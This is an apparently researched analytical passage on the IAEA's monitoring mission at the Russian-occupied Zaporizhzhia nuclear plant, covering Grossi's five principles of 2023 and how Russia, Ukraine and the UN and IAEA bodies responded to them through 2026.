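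By then Ukraine had changed its position. In early August its leaders formally asked for a mission, with the option of a permanent presence until Ukraine regained control of the plant. They wanted the mission to travel at Ukraine's request and under Ukraine's safeguards agreement, and to include military experts. On 19 August President Macron of France spoke to President Putin. A widely reported account of the call implied that Putin had accepted a route through Ukraine, but Nuclear Engineering International pointed out that the Kremlin's account did not mention one.

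Grossi and his team left Vienna on 29 August and were in Kyiv by the next day, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission heads for Zaporizhzhia*. They then drove across the front line, as Ukraine had wanted, and Russian officials met them on the other side and showed them around. Each government could claim a gain from this arrangement, but it meant that every later team would need both armies to hold their fire along the road.

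### What the first mission found

The mission reached the plant on 1 September, several hours late because of fighting near the route. The Daily Beast's *UN Watchdog Finds Extensive Damage at Zaporozhzhia Nuclear Power Plant in Ukraine* puts the team at 14 people, and 13 UN support and security staff also helped with the deployment. Grossi and some of the others left the same evening. Several experts left on 5 September and two stayed, according to Interfax's *IAEA experts remaining at Zaporizhzhya NPP to be subject to rotation*.

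Over those few days the team inspected control rooms, turbine halls, the diesel generators, the electrical yard and the damaged roofs. Its safeguards inspectors completed the overdue checks at two reactors and examined the seals on the spent-fuel casks. The IAEA published its findings on 6 September:

- Shelling had damaged, among other places, the roof of a building that held fresh fuel and solid radioactive waste, and the building that housed the central alarm station.
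- Russian military trucks stood on the ground floor of two turbine halls, and more vehicles were parked under the walkway between the reactors.
- Russian troops occupied the emergency centre, and the replacement had no independent power or ventilation and no internet connection.
- Staff needed the army's permission to reach the cooling ponds.
- The fire brigade had 80 people instead of 150, and four in ten of the posts in physical protection were empty.

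The agency judged that all seven pillars were compromised, but found no sign that anyone had diverted nuclear material. It distinguished what its team was told from what the team verified. Ukrainian managers said that every safety system at the plant was working normally, but the team verified this at only one reactor, Unit 6, when it visited the control room. The distinction matters because some of what the managers reported must have been hard to say freely with Russian soldiers in the building.

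Energoatom complained that Russian forces had kept the team out of the emergency centre. Grossi denied that anyone had hidden anything from him and said he had seen what he asked to see, Nuclear Engineering International reported. He also said that knowing inspectors were there and reporting immediately had a "very important stabilising effect" for anyone with "intentions towards the plant".

This is the witness effect, and the first days did not support it. Shelling stopped briefly on 1 September after the inspectors arrived, but on the night of 2 September it disabled the last main power line. On 3 September the team had to move to the ground floor of the administrative building because shells were landing nearby. Ukraine reported more hits on the site the next day, including one on top of the building that held the fresh fuel. Brazil's ambassador told the Security Council on 6 September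 that he was worried that even the prospect of a mission had not stopped the bombardment. But a few days is a short trial, and there may have been some restraint that no one could observe.

The early arguments also showed a difficulty with the tripwire effect. Monitors whom an attacker is afraid of hitting also protect anyone near them. Nebenzia accused Ukraine of trying to capture the plant just before the mission arrived, and said Grossi's team would have become human shields for Ukrainian saboteurs if the attempt had succeeded. Ukraine accused Russia of using the whole plant as a shield for its soldiers. Because the Russian army held the plant, foreigners there would mainly discourage Ukraine from attacking it, unless Ukraine was right that Russia was doing the shelling.

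### A monitor's day

The permanent mission began with the two experts who stayed on. It had four members by October 2022 and three in January 2023.

With so few people for six reactors, most of the work is routine checking. The monitors meet the plant's managers and ask about power lines, maintenance, staffing and any new damage. They then walk through one part of the site, such as a turbine hall or a generator building, on a planned inspection that the industry calls a walkdown. There they read gauges, look for damage and military equipment, and interview operators about shifts and spare parts. They also measure radiation and check the agency's seals and cameras. They note explosions and gunfire day and night, with the time and a rough distance. They send all of this to Vienna, where Grossi's office decides what to publish.

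### Why nobody could agree on a protection zone

On 6 September Grossi asked the Security Council to support a "nuclear safety and security protection zone", limited to the plant and its perimeter. He called it an interim measure and said little about what the zone would forbid. In its report, the IAEA asked for an end to shelling on and near the site and for the removal of vehicles from places where they could interfere with safety equipment. At the same meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, asking Russia to withdraw all troops and equipment from a demilitarized perimeter and Ukraine to promise not to move into it.

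The positions in the table come from the record of that meeting (UN Security Council, *Threats to international peace and security*, 2022) and from both governments' statements in the following months.

| Issue | Guterres | Grossi | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian troops | Leave the perimeter | Move vehicles away from safety equipment | Leave the plant and the town of Enerhodar | Stay as guards |
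| Firing | None at or from the site | None on or near the site | Denied ever attacking the plant | Ukraine must stop |
| Control of the plant | Operators free to do their work | Operator's normal authority restored | Full return to Ukraine | Russian control continues |

President Zelensky asked what "protection" meant and said Ukraine could support the zone if it meant demilitarizing the plant. Cyprus Mail's *Power cut after blasts near Ukraine nuclear plant, IAEA report awaited* (2022) noted that Russia had already refused requests to pull its forces back. Russian officials argued that the plant would be more vulnerable without Russian guards.

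No boundary could have resolved this disagreement, because each government had good reason to refuse the version of the zone that the other could accept. If Russian troops left, Russia would lose the plant, since the IAEA had no guards to replace them and only a promise would keep Ukrainian forces from crossing the river to take it. If the troops stayed and both sides merely stopped firing, Russia would hold the plant more safely than before, and Ukraine would have helped to protect the occupation.

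Agreement became even harder in the autumn. On 30 September Russia declared that it had annexed the Zaporizhzhia region, and on 5 October Putin ordered his government to take over the plant as federal property. Any agreement on a zone around the plant now raised the question of whose territory it was on. Grossi met Zelensky in Kyiv on 6 October and Putin in St Petersburg five days later, without a breakthrough. Participants later told journalists that on the night of 19 October Ukrainian special forces tried to cross the reservoir by boat and retake the plant, but failed. If their account is accurate, Ukraine was prepared to fight for the plant while IAEA experts were living there, and Russia had grounds to fear what would follow a withdrawal.

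The IAEA's own Board had also made Grossi's task harder on 15 September by deploring Russia's "persistent violent actions against nuclear facilities in Ukraine". The criticism was deserved, but he still needed Russia's consent for the zone and for every change of staff.

### The shelling of November 2022

A new team of four arrived on 3 November and found the plant running on diesel generators. Shelling the previous evening had disconnected the main 750 kV line, and the backup line failed shortly after midnight, according to the IAEA's *Update 123* (2022). Grossi's zone would have done little to prevent such failures, because it would have covered only the last stretch of power lines that run for many kilometres through the war zone.

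The heaviest shelling since the mission began came on the evening of 19 November and the following morning. The monitors heard more than a dozen blasts on the second day and saw some of the explosions from their windows. When they walked the site on 21 November to record the damage, they found a leaking condensate tank and hits on the main road past the reactors and on the roof of an auxiliary building. The reactors were stable and the fuel and waste stores were intact, but Grossi said the shells had missed important safety equipment by "metres, not kilometres".

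Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the shelling. Energoatom argued that the shells had hit exactly the equipment needed to restart Units 5 and 6, and it thought this pointed to Russia. The IAEA did not say who was responsible.

The November bombardment was a much better test of the monitors than the first week of September, because they had been there for eleven weeks and both armies knew it. Their presence did not prevent many hours of shelling, in which any shell might have killed one of them, but it did change what the rest of the world knew. In March Grossi had passed on a report of one projectile, whereas in November his own staff could describe the damage within about a day, and neither government could plausibly deny or exaggerate it. As with most of the OSCE's reports, though, readers had to work out for themselves who had fired.

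### The late rotation and a new approach

The fifth team, of three people, arrived in early January 2023 and was due to leave about a month later. Its replacements were already in Ukraine but could not cross the front. Russia and Ukraine gave conflicting reasons for the delay, and Grossi appealed to both to be practical, as World Nuclear News' *Grossi's appeal over delay to IAEA staff rotation at Zaporizhzhia* (2023) reported. The sixth team reached the plant at the beginning of March, more than three weeks late, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *IAEA head announces rotation of agency's mission to ZNPP*.

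Monitoring continued during the delay because the old team stayed until the new one came, but three people spent about two months in a posting planned for one month. The delay also showed that the two governments had to renew their August 2022 consent to the mission at every rotation, and that either could withhold it without formally expelling anyone.

The talks on the zone had meanwhile stalled. In February both sides still accepted the idea in principle, World Nuclear News reported, but had not agreed on the zone's size or what to allow inside it. When Grossi visited the plant again on 29 March, he said he was now focusing less on territory, which had caused too many problems, and more on what both sides should avoid doing. He continued the discussion with Russian officials in Kaliningrad a week later.

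Rules of conduct avoided some of the zone's difficulties. They needed no map, so neither government had to sign anything about whose land the plant stood on. Ukraine had already told the Security Council that it never used force against the plant in a way that endangered it, and Russia had said that it kept no heavy weapons there. Rules against attacking the plant and against storing heavy weapons at it would only require each government to keep doing what it said it was doing. But they would leave Russian troops at the plant. Grossi took five such principles to the Security Council on 30 May 2023.

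## May 2023: the five principles and the responses of Russia, Ukraine and the Security Council

The Security Council met on the afternoon of 30 May 2023, with Switzerland's foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, in the chair. Grossi reported that the plant had lost all off-site power seven times since the invasion, and warned that fighting in the region might soon increase considerably. "We are rolling a dice," he said, according to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, International Atomic Energy Agency Director Outlines Five Principles*. He then asked Russia and Ukraine to observe five principles. In slightly shortened form:

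1. Nobody should attack the plant or attack from it, and in particular nobody should target the reactors, spent fuel storage, other critical infrastructure or personnel.
2. Nobody should use the plant to store or base heavy weapons, which Grossi listed as tanks, rocket launchers, and artillery with its ammunition. The same goes for military personnel "that could be used for an attack from the plant".
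3. Nobody should put off-site power to the plant at risk, and "all efforts should be made" to keep it available and secure at all times.
4. Structures, systems and components essential to the plant's safe and secure operation should have protection from attacks and sabotage.
5. Nobody should take any action that undermines these principles.

The original wording of the five principles, which Grossi repeated to the IAEA's Board the following week, mentions neither Russia nor Ukraine. Each principle uses "should", which treaty drafters normally use for recommendations, rather than "shall", which they use to create a duty.

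### What each principle forbids

The first principle, which bans attacks both from and against the plant, is the clearest of the five. Ukrainian officials had accused Russia in 2022 of shelling towns across the reservoir from beside the reactors, so a rule that banned only attacks against the plant would have favoured Russia. The principle is also broader than Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, which covers only attacks that may cause a severe release. A single rifle shot at the training centre would breach the principle even though it could not harm a reactor.

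The plant's boundary is less clear. Most of the staff live in the neighbouring town of Enerhodar, where a drone could kill an engineer at home without hitting the plant. The thermal power station next door, which has supplied backup power in the past, raises the same difficulty.

Monitors can check for attacks on the plant fairly well. When they hear an explosion, they ask to see where it happened, photograph the crater and any fragments, and compare these with the managers' account. Firing from the plant is harder to document, because a mobile launcher can fire and drive off within minutes, and an explosion heard at night might be outgoing fire, incoming fire or a mine.

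The second principle has the most important qualifier. On the natural reading, it forbids tanks at the plant for any purpose, but forbids soldiers only if they could be used for an attack from the plant. Taken literally, this would cover every soldier with a rifle, since any of them could leave the plant and join an assault. In practice the qualifier allows guards to stay. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA chief unveils vital guidelines to prevent nuclear accident at Zaporizhia* noted that the Russian national guard had been protecting the station since 2022, and Russia could describe everyone it kept there as a guard. Article 56 has a similar but tighter exception for defenders, which restricts them to weapons suited to repelling an attack.

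The IAEA's text introduces its list of heavy weapons with "i.e.", which makes the list complete. (Some accounts of the speech changed this to "such as", which would make the items only examples.) The list leaves out armoured personnel carriers, army lorries, mines and anti-aircraft missiles, and the text does not define the weapons it includes. By contrast, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe defines artillery by calibre, from 100 millimetres up, and battle tanks by weight and gun, so that inspectors could count both.

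A monitor who gets into a turbine hall can see whether it holds a tank, and monitors can count soldiers. But the qualifier depends on what the soldiers are there to do, which nobody can observe on a walkdown.

The third principle, on off-site power, applies furthest from the plant, and in it Grossi went beyond settled law. An army that cuts a distant power line may not have breached Article 56, but it has clearly put off-site power at risk. Almost any strike on Ukraine's grid adds some risk to the plant's supply, and the principle sets no threshold for how much is too much. It is also unclear who must make "all efforts" and what those efforts include. An army might comply by holding its fire, or it might also have to let repair crews through and clear mines for them.

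Loss of power is the easiest event for monitors to confirm, since control room instruments record when each line fails. The cause is harder to confirm because it may be a shell, a storm or a fault tens of kilometres away on the other side of the front, where the team cannot go.

The fourth principle overlaps with the first but adds sabotage, such as someone inside the plant placing an explosive charge beside a pump. It also calls for protecting the equipment, which goes beyond not attacking it and falls mainly to whoever holds the site. This was awkward for Ukraine, because asking Russia to protect the equipment comes close to treating Russia as its proper custodian.

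Nuclear engineers keep lists of the equipment on which safety depends, so "essential" has a fairly exact meaning inside the plant's fence. Monitors can work through such a list on their walkdowns, watch tests of the diesel generators and look for explosives, although only in rooms that the Russians open to them. The meaning is much less exact for structures outside the fence. For example, it is unclear whether the Kakhovka dam, which broke a week after Grossi's speech, had counted as essential to the plant.

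The last principle is a catch-all that forbids nothing specific. It is useful for conduct that the other four miss, such as turning back a repair crew or restarting a reactor near the front line. But monitors have nothing to measure under it, so any finding of a breach would rest on Grossi's judgement, which a government could dispute.

The table applies the wording to examples, several of which Council members alleged at the same meeting. A lawyer for either government could contest most of these readings.

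| Situation | Principle | Does the wording forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone hits the training centre | 1 | Yes, whoever sent it |
| A tank stands in a turbine hall | 2 | Yes, whatever its purpose |
| An army lorry stands in a turbine hall | 2 | No, unless it carries listed weapons or munitions |
| Soldiers with rifles guard the gates | 2 | No, if they are only guards |
| Soldiers build firing positions on reactor roofs | 2, 5 | Unclear: the positions may be defensive, but they invite attack |
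| Troops lay mines along the perimeter | 4, 5 | Not by name |
| A missile hits a substation 200 km away | 3 | Only if the plant's supply depends on it |
| Managers keep monitors out of a building | None | No |

### What Grossi left out

As the last row of the table shows, none of the five principles gives the monitors a right of access, although checking compliance with any of them depends on it. Malta's representative told the Council that Rosatom had still not let the IAEA into the thermal power station, despite assurances that it would. Denying that access broke a promise to the agency but did not violate any of the five principles.

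The five principles are also narrower than the seven pillars of 2022. Grossi kept physical integrity, working safety equipment and off-site power, and rephrased them in terms of what armies should avoid. He left out the pillars on supplies, radiation monitoring, communication with the regulator and the freedom of staff from undue pressure. The principles cover attacks on personnel, but not interrogation or threats by the soldiers occupying the plant.

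The larger omissions, a call for Russian troops to leave and a statement on who owns the plant, were deliberate. Including either would have revived the dispute that had blocked the protection zone.

The principles carry no penalties either. A government that breaks one does not lose any right or face a hearing, and the other government is not released from its own restraint. By contrast, a material breach can end a demilitarized zone under Article 60 of the Protocol, so each side risks losing the zone if it breaks the terms.

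No one signed the five principles, although Kyiv Independent's *IAEA chief presents deal to protect Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* called the text both a deal and an agreement. Grossi had consulted both governments at length, but he established the principles himself by announcing them. The United Nations' video log records him telling the Council that they "are hereby established". The IAEA has since described them in much the same way, as principles that its Director General established at a meeting of the Council.

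### The reporting clause

Grossi added one means of enforcement. From that day the mission would report to him on whether the parties were observing the principles, and he promised the Board that he would "report publicly on any violations of them." He repeated the promise later in June, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Grossi underlines determination to publicly report any violations at Zaporizhia NPP*.

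Until then, the monitors had checked the condition of the plant. The clause also gave them rules about conduct to apply. It was meant to supply publicity for the witness effect, so that an attacker could expect somebody to see the attack and the head of a UN-linked agency to announce it.

But Grossi did not promise to identify who had committed a violation, so he could keep his word by reporting only that someone had broken the first principle on a certain night. He also set no standard of evidence, no deadline and no procedure for the accused government to reply. Grossi alone decided whether to call an event a violation, and he needed the consent of both governments to get his next team across the front line.

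Under this arrangement, as before, only Grossi publishes findings. The monitors, who have to live among Russian soldiers, therefore don't have to accuse them. But when Grossi does not report a violation, outsiders cannot tell whether the team saw nothing or he judged that what it saw was not a breach.

### Russia's answer

Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, did not object to any of the five principles. UN News' *IAEA chief outlines five principles to avert nuclear ‘catastrophe’ in Ukraine* quotes him as saying they matched "measures that we've already been implementing for a long time", under decisions taken at the national level. He said that nobody had ever attacked from the plant, that Russia had never placed heavy weapons or munitions there, and that it had no military personnel on the site who could be used in an attack.

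Nebenzia's last denial closely follows the qualifier in the second principle. He denied that there were soldiers at the plant of the kind Grossi's wording excluded, but he did not deny that there were any soldiers there.

He also blamed Kyiv for the failure of the protection zone, saying it was unable to negotiate and unwilling to promise not to shell the plant. He warned that Russia would respond "extremely harshly" to any Ukrainian attack on the plant, its power lines or Enerhodar, and said he hoped the IAEA would show its impartiality by openly condemning Ukraine.

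He did not accept the principles as an obligation. He described what Russia was already doing and said it intended to take all possible measures in line with its own legislation and the treaties it had joined. By his account, the principles changed nothing because Russia was already following them. The reference to national decisions also fitted Russia's position that the plant was on Russian territory, where it needed to follow only its own rules.

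Still, the speech gave the monitors a public claim to check. A tank in a turbine hall would already have been a safety problem, but after the speech it would also have contradicted a categorical denial by Russia's ambassador.

### Ukraine's answer

Ukraine's ambassador, Sergiy Kyslytsya, gave a very different account. He said Russia had about 500 military personnel and 50 heavy weapons at the plant, had put equipment, munitions and explosives in the turbine buildings of Units 1, 2 and 4, and had mined the perimeter. If he was right, Russia was in breach of the second principle in the wording Grossi read out. The monitors were living at the plant, so in theory they could find out which ambassador's account was closer to the truth.

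Kyslytsya supported Grossi's aim of restoring nuclear safety but thought the principles incomplete. Because a foreign state was occupying the plant, he argued, full demilitarization and de-occupation had to complement them. He suggested three additions:

- Russia would withdraw its troops and all other personnel who were at the station illegally.
- The plant would have a guaranteed, uninterrupted power supply from territory under Ukrainian control.
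- A humanitarian corridor would let managers, operators and repair staff rotate in and out.

The first demand had already blocked the protection zone, and Russia was never likely to accept it. The other two were more practical. The power guarantee would have kept the plant connected to Ukraine's grid, which would have helped safety and made it harder for Russia to connect the plant to its own grid. The corridor would have addressed a staff shortage. Grossi told the Council that the plant could not go on operating with so few staff, and Malta's representative said the corridor deserved serious consideration. But it would also have let Ukraine choose at least some of the people who ran the plant, so it too raised the question of who was in charge.

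Ukraine also said that it had never resorted, and would never resort, to any action that could lead to a nuclear incident at the plant. This promise is firmer than anything Nebenzia offered, but narrower than the first principle, which rules out attacks "of any kind". For example, Ukraine could attack a Russian vehicle by the gate with a small drone and still claim to have kept its word, because such an attack could not plausibly cause a nuclear incident.

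Kyslytsya doubted that any deal with Russia was worth much. "One could hardly consider Russia to be a reliable partner," he said. That doubt fairly directly explains why Ukraine was reluctant to endorse the five principles without additions. If Russia kept the plant and ignored the principles, Ukraine would have restrained its own forces and got nothing in return.

### The other members of the Council

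Eight of the other 14 members pressed Russia to leave or give the plant back: Albania, Ecuador, France, Japan, Malta, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. France held Russia solely responsible for the situation. Barbara Woodward of the United Kingdom cited new imagery of sandbag fighting positions on the roofs of several reactor buildings, which she took as evidence that Russia had made the reactors part of its defensive plans. Linda Thomas-Greenfield of the United States urged everyone to support the principles and complained of reports that Russia had diverted data that the plant's monitoring sensors should send to Ukraine.

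These governments saw the principles as a stopgap. Britain held that nobody could ensure the plant's safe operation while Russia controlled it, which implies that even full compliance with the principles would not have been enough.

China avoided assigning blame. Its representative, Geng Shuang, supported Grossi's initiative and asked the parties to avoid endangering nuclear facilities. He said the plant was only one aspect of a crisis that needed a political settlement, and he wanted countries with influence to stop "pouring oil on the fire", presumably a reference to Western arms deliveries.

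Brazil's João Genésio de Almeida Filho made the most useful procedural suggestion of the afternoon when he asked each party to confirm individually to the IAEA that it intended to adhere to the five principles. Separate letters would have spared Russia and Ukraine from signing anything together or agreeing on whose land the plant stood. They would also have given Grossi two short statements to quote back to the parties, instead of two long speeches full of accusations. Almeida Filho cited the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear material as an example of technical cooperation that had built trust between rivals. Neither Nebenzia nor Kyslytsya plainly told the Council that his country intended to adhere to the principles.

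Ghana's Khalilah Hackman renewed the earlier call for a demilitarized zone in and around the plant. She was also the speaker who cited Article 56 by number. Gabon also still wanted an agreed security zone. The United Arab Emirates drew attention to the laws of war. It also cited the Black Sea grain deal, which Russia and Ukraine had recently extended for 60 days, as proof that the two could cooperate on a narrow subject. Russia left the deal seven weeks later. Mozambique backed any measure that might prevent an accident and called for an end to hostilities.

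Grossi spoke again at the end. He was encouraged by the support and called the day a step in the right direction. A week later he told the IAEA's Board that the principles had received "very clear expressions of support".

That summary was generous, because in the UN's account of the meeting only Switzerland, France, the United States, China and Brazil clearly supported the five principles themselves. Most of the others praised the IAEA's work or its seven pillars and then turned to the war. The account condenses each speech, so some speakers may have said more. But general praise for the IAEA was easy to give and didn't commit anyone to the five principles.

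### What the support amounted to in law

The meeting was a briefing, with no draft resolution and no vote. Under the UN Charter, member states must carry out the Council's decisions, but a decision of this sort needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia is a permanent member and could have vetoed any text that went further than it liked. The Council also did not issue a formal statement through its president, which would have been weaker but would have recorded a common position. Such a statement requires the agreement of all fifteen members.

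Grossi could not impose the principles on his own authority, because the IAEA's statute does not let him tell armies where to put their tanks. It lets him run the agency, and lets the agency set safety standards that governments may adopt.

A state can sometimes also bind itself legally by announcing in public what it will do. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had done this when its president and ministers declared that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Court looked for a clear intention to be bound. Nebenzia's speech hardly shows one, since he described existing practice and reserved Russia's freedom to act under its own law. Kyslytsya's promise never to cause a nuclear incident comes closer, but a court would probably hesitate to treat a sentence in a wartime debate as a legal undertaking, especially since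 he asked for more conditions in the same speech.

So the principles had political weight but no legal force of their own. Russia and Ukraine were still bound by Article 56, which overlaps with the first and fourth principles. Where the principles went further than existing law, as they did on distant power lines, their only basis was Grossi's request.

### From the Council to the votes

Support for the principles became more formal in other bodies, where Russia has no veto. The most important vote came in the UN General Assembly on 11 July 2024. The General Assembly's *Safety and security of nuclear facilities of Ukraine* (2024) records 99 votes in favour, 9 against and 60 abstentions, with 25 members not voting. The nine opponents were Belarus, Burundi, Cuba, Eritrea, Mali, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Syria, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Demanding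 Russian Federation Immediately Return Full Control*.

The Assembly called on all parties to the conflict "to implement fully" the seven pillars and the five principles (IAEA, 2024). This was much clearer than anything the Security Council had produced. But the same resolution demanded that Russia immediately return the plant to Ukraine. The principles had avoided ownership so that Russia could accept them, and Ukraine's supporters now put the principles and ownership into one text. Russia therefore voted against a resolution endorsing rules it claimed to be following already. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so this one was not binding.

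The IAEA has two political bodies of its own. The General Conference of all its roughly 180 member states meets every September, and the 35-member Board of Governors meets several times a year. By March 2026 the Board had passed seven resolutions on Ukraine, three of them in 2022, before the principles existed.

| Date | Body | Votes in favour | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly | 99 | Return the plant to Ukraine, implement the pillars and principles |
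| September 2024 | IAEA General Conference | 65 | Russian personnel should leave, the plant should return to Ukrainian control |
| December 2024 | IAEA Board | 22 | Attacks on substations that feed nuclear plants are unacceptable |
| September 2025 | IAEA General Conference | 62 | Russian personnel should leave, the plant should return to Ukrainian control |
| March 2026 | IAEA Board | 20 | Attacks on off-site power threaten nuclear safety |
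| September 2026 | IAEA General Conference | 63 | Demilitarize the plant, restore Ukrainian control |

The General Conference has passed a resolution on the subject every year since 2023, and the number of votes has barely changed. The 2024 text had 52 co-sponsors, according to 112.ua's *IAEA demands de-occupation of ZNPP and its return under Ukraine's control*. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA urges Russia to withdraw from Zaporizhia* reported that a year later the Conference expressed "grave concern" that Russia had ignored its repeated calls to withdraw, and called on it again to do so.

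Both sides describe these votes selectively. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry welcomed the 2025 result of 62 in favour, 7 against and 46 abstentions as an absolute majority, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian MFA welcomes adoption of IAEA resolution on nuclear safety* (2025). This is correct if only the 115 states that took part are counted, since 54% of them voted in favour. In the 2026 vote, 63 states voted in favour, according to UNN's *Резолюцию по ядерной безопасности Украины поддержали 63 страны* (2026). Russia's Foreign Ministry pointed out that most delegations had either declined to support the text or stayed out of the vote, which is also correct, because 63 is about a third of the membership. However, few states side with Russia outright, and those that voted yes or no in 2025 favoured the resolution by almost nine to one.

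Russia has treated the resolutions as worthless. In September 2026 its Foreign Ministry called the latest one legally and politically void and said Russia would carry out none of its provisions, as Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В МИД назвали резолюцию Генконференции МАГАТЭ по Украине юридически ничтожной* (2026) reported. RIA Novosti's *Авторов резолюции по Украине не интересуют гарантии МАГАТЭ, заявил МИД* (2026) reported the ministry's claim that the drafters, Canada and Ukraine, only wanted to settle political scores with Russia. The ministry said Russia would continue to ensure the plant's safety. This restated, less politely, Nebenzia's 2023 position that Russia decides what safety requires and no outside body can instruct it.

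The Board's later resolutions focused less on who holds the plant and more on the power supply, the subject of the third principle. In December 2024 the Board met at Ukraine's request and adopted a Ukrainian draft on strikes against electrical substations (Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, *The IAEA Board of Governors adopted a Ukrainian resolution*, 2024). The Netherlands requested another extraordinary meeting, held on 30 January 2026, after repeated Russian strikes on Ukraine's energy system (Davenport, *IAEA Board Discusses Nuclear Safety in Ukraine*, 2026).

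The resulting resolution passed on 5 March 2026 with 20 votes in favour, 4 against and 10 abstentions. China, Niger, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to Kyiv Post's *US Opposes UN Nuclear Watchdog Resolution on Ukraine Power Grid Strikes*. The United States had never before opposed a Board resolution on Ukraine. In a statement quoted in The Financial Express' *US opposes IAEA board resolution condemning attacks on Ukraine’s power grid*, it said it still supported the IAEA's work in the country but considered the text "unnecessary" and unhelpful to peace. Brazil, Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

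The wording was weaker than in earlier resolutions, according to Internazionale's *US opposes IAEA board resolution condemning attacks on Ukraine’s power grid* (2026), but the Board stated that attacks on the infrastructure that supplies nuclear plants, including Zaporizhzhia, "represent a direct threat to nuclear safety and security". This makes the third principle slightly less vague, since it confirms that a strike on a distant substation can fall under it.

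The American vote matters more than the wording, because the witness effect depends on governments willing to act against whoever is blamed. In May 2023 the United States urged every member of the Council to support the principles and to demand that Russia leave the plant. Less than three years later it voted against a milder text on the plants' power supply, while pressing Ukraine to accept a quick peace. An attacker in 2026 had less reason to expect that an IAEA finding against it would lead to American penalties.

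### Did the loose wording help?

The main argument for the second principle's ambiguous wording is that almost seven months of talks on a protection zone had led nowhere. Once Grossi turned to rules of conduct, he took two months to produce a text that neither government rejected. Russia would have refused a stricter second principle that sent its guards away, and Ukraine would have refused one that expressly allowed them to stay. Each side could interpret the phrase about troops that could attack from the plant in a way that suited it.

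The principles have also lasted. The General Assembly later endorsed them, and in the IAEA's *Update 342* of March 2026, Grossi was still reminding both sides to abide by them.

The objection is that the two governments gave up nothing by assenting in this way, so they faced no penalty for breaking their word. Ukrainian critics have made a similar argument. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *IAEA at the Zaporizhzhya NPP* mockingly calls the rules "Schrödinger's Principles", because the IAEA's report on the mission's first two years dates the first violation to April 2024, a little over ten months after the rules were introduced. It also accuses the IAEA of keeping silent in that report about Russia's destructive role.

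The second principle is the best example of this criticism. IAEA staff kept reporting armed troops and military equipment at the site. *IAEA's report highlights Russia's military presence at Zaporizhzhia NPP*, from Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, treats this as a plain breach. The IAEA reported the same facts without calling them a breach, and the wording did not require it to, since the troops might be guards and the equipment might not be on the list. The qualifier allowed Russia to accept the principle and still keep its soldiers at the plant without breaking it, and it allowed the IAEA to avoid making an accusation.

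Vague wording was only part of the problem. The first principle is clear enough that when drones hit the plant in April 2024, the IAEA recorded a violation without having to argue over definitions, and the Security Council met about it. The attacker still faced no visible consequences, because the IAEA did not say who it was. A promise by Grossi to name violators might have changed that, if he could have kept it without losing access to the plant.

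Better drafting probably would have helped the second principle, and it need not have required a withdrawal. Grossi could have asked Russia to declare how many guards it kept at the plant and what weapons and vehicles they had, then sent the monitors to count them. Arms control inspectors have made such counts for decades. Russia might well have refused, because this would have given Ukraine useful information about the garrison. But Nebenzia had just told the Council that the plant held no heavy weapons or attack troops, so a refusal to let anyone count would have been awkward to explain.

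## June 2023 to November 2024: what the monitors could see and why they named no attacker

Five weeks after Grossi announced the principles, Ukraine made an accusation that took the monitors a month to check, though they should have been able to do it in an afternoon.

### Explosives on the roofs and mines at the fence

On 4 July 2023 the Ukrainian military said explosive devices were on the outer roofs of Units 3 and 4, RFE/RL reported. President Zelensky spoke of "objects resembling explosives" and said Russia might be planning to simulate an attack on the plant, according to DW's *IAEA finds no explosives on Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant roofs* (2023). Interfax (2023) reported that an adviser to the plant's Russian operator denied Zelensky's claim, while the Kremlin's spokesman warned of a high risk of Ukrainian sabotage.

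The monitors lived a short distance from the roofs in question. By 5 July they had walked through parts of the site without seeing mines or explosives, but nobody had let them onto the roofs, and Grossi called that access essential in the IAEA's *Update 171* (2023). Over the next two weeks they entered the reactor buildings of Units 1 to 4 and again saw no explosives, according to *Update 174* (2023). They reached the two roofs on the afternoon of 3 August, and the IAEA announced that they had found no mines or explosives there or on the turbine hall roofs, which they could see clearly from above.

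The finding came too late to settle the argument. Soldiers can carry a box down from a roof in minutes, so an empty roof on 3 August is weak evidence about 4 July. Ukraine could still maintain that the Russians had removed the devices, and Russia that there had never been any. RFE/RL's Ukrainian investigative unit published commercial satellite images from 5 July that showed unidentified objects on the roof of Unit 4, but in such images a crate of explosives looks much like any other crate. The objects may have been surveillance equipment, which the monitors later found on another reactor building.

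The staged attack that Ukraine had warned of never happened. The IAEA monitors may have deterred Russia, because they would have heard the explosion and asked to inspect the damage. But Ukraine may also have been mistaken that Russia was planning an attack.

While waiting for access to the roofs, the team confirmed another Ukrainian accusation. Ukraine's ambassador had told the Security Council in May that Russia had mined the plant's perimeter, and on 23 July the monitors saw directional anti-personnel mines between the inner and outer fences. The mines faced away from the plant, in an area closed to operating staff. The plant's managers told the monitors that placing them was a military decision. According to the IAEA, Grossi said the mines were inconsistent with the agency's safety standards and put extra psychological pressure on staff, although the agency's first assessment was that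 a detonation should not affect the safety systems. He did not call them a violation of the five principles, none of which mentions mines. The mines disappeared in November 2023 and were back by 19 January 2024, according to the IAEA's *Update 207*.

The monitors established the mines' type, location and date, and Russia could no longer plausibly deny that the mines were there. There was also no doubt about who had laid them, though Grossi's statement referred only to the "military", without saying whose.

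### Places the team could not see

The table lists what the plant's managers refused the monitors, or showed them late, between July 2023 and April 2024.

| Place or information | Restriction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Roofs of Units 3 and 4 | Closed in early July 2023 | Team admitted on 3 August |
| Roof of Unit 2 | Closed in August and September 2023 | Team admitted in October |
| Roofs of Units 1, 5 and 6 | Still closed in October 2023 | A roof visit planned for 19 December did not happen |
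| Parts of all six turbine halls | Closed from 18 October 2023 | Still closed in mid-January 2024 |
| Reactor halls of Units 1, 2 and 6 | Closed in December 2023 | Only Unit 6 open by 19 January 2024 |
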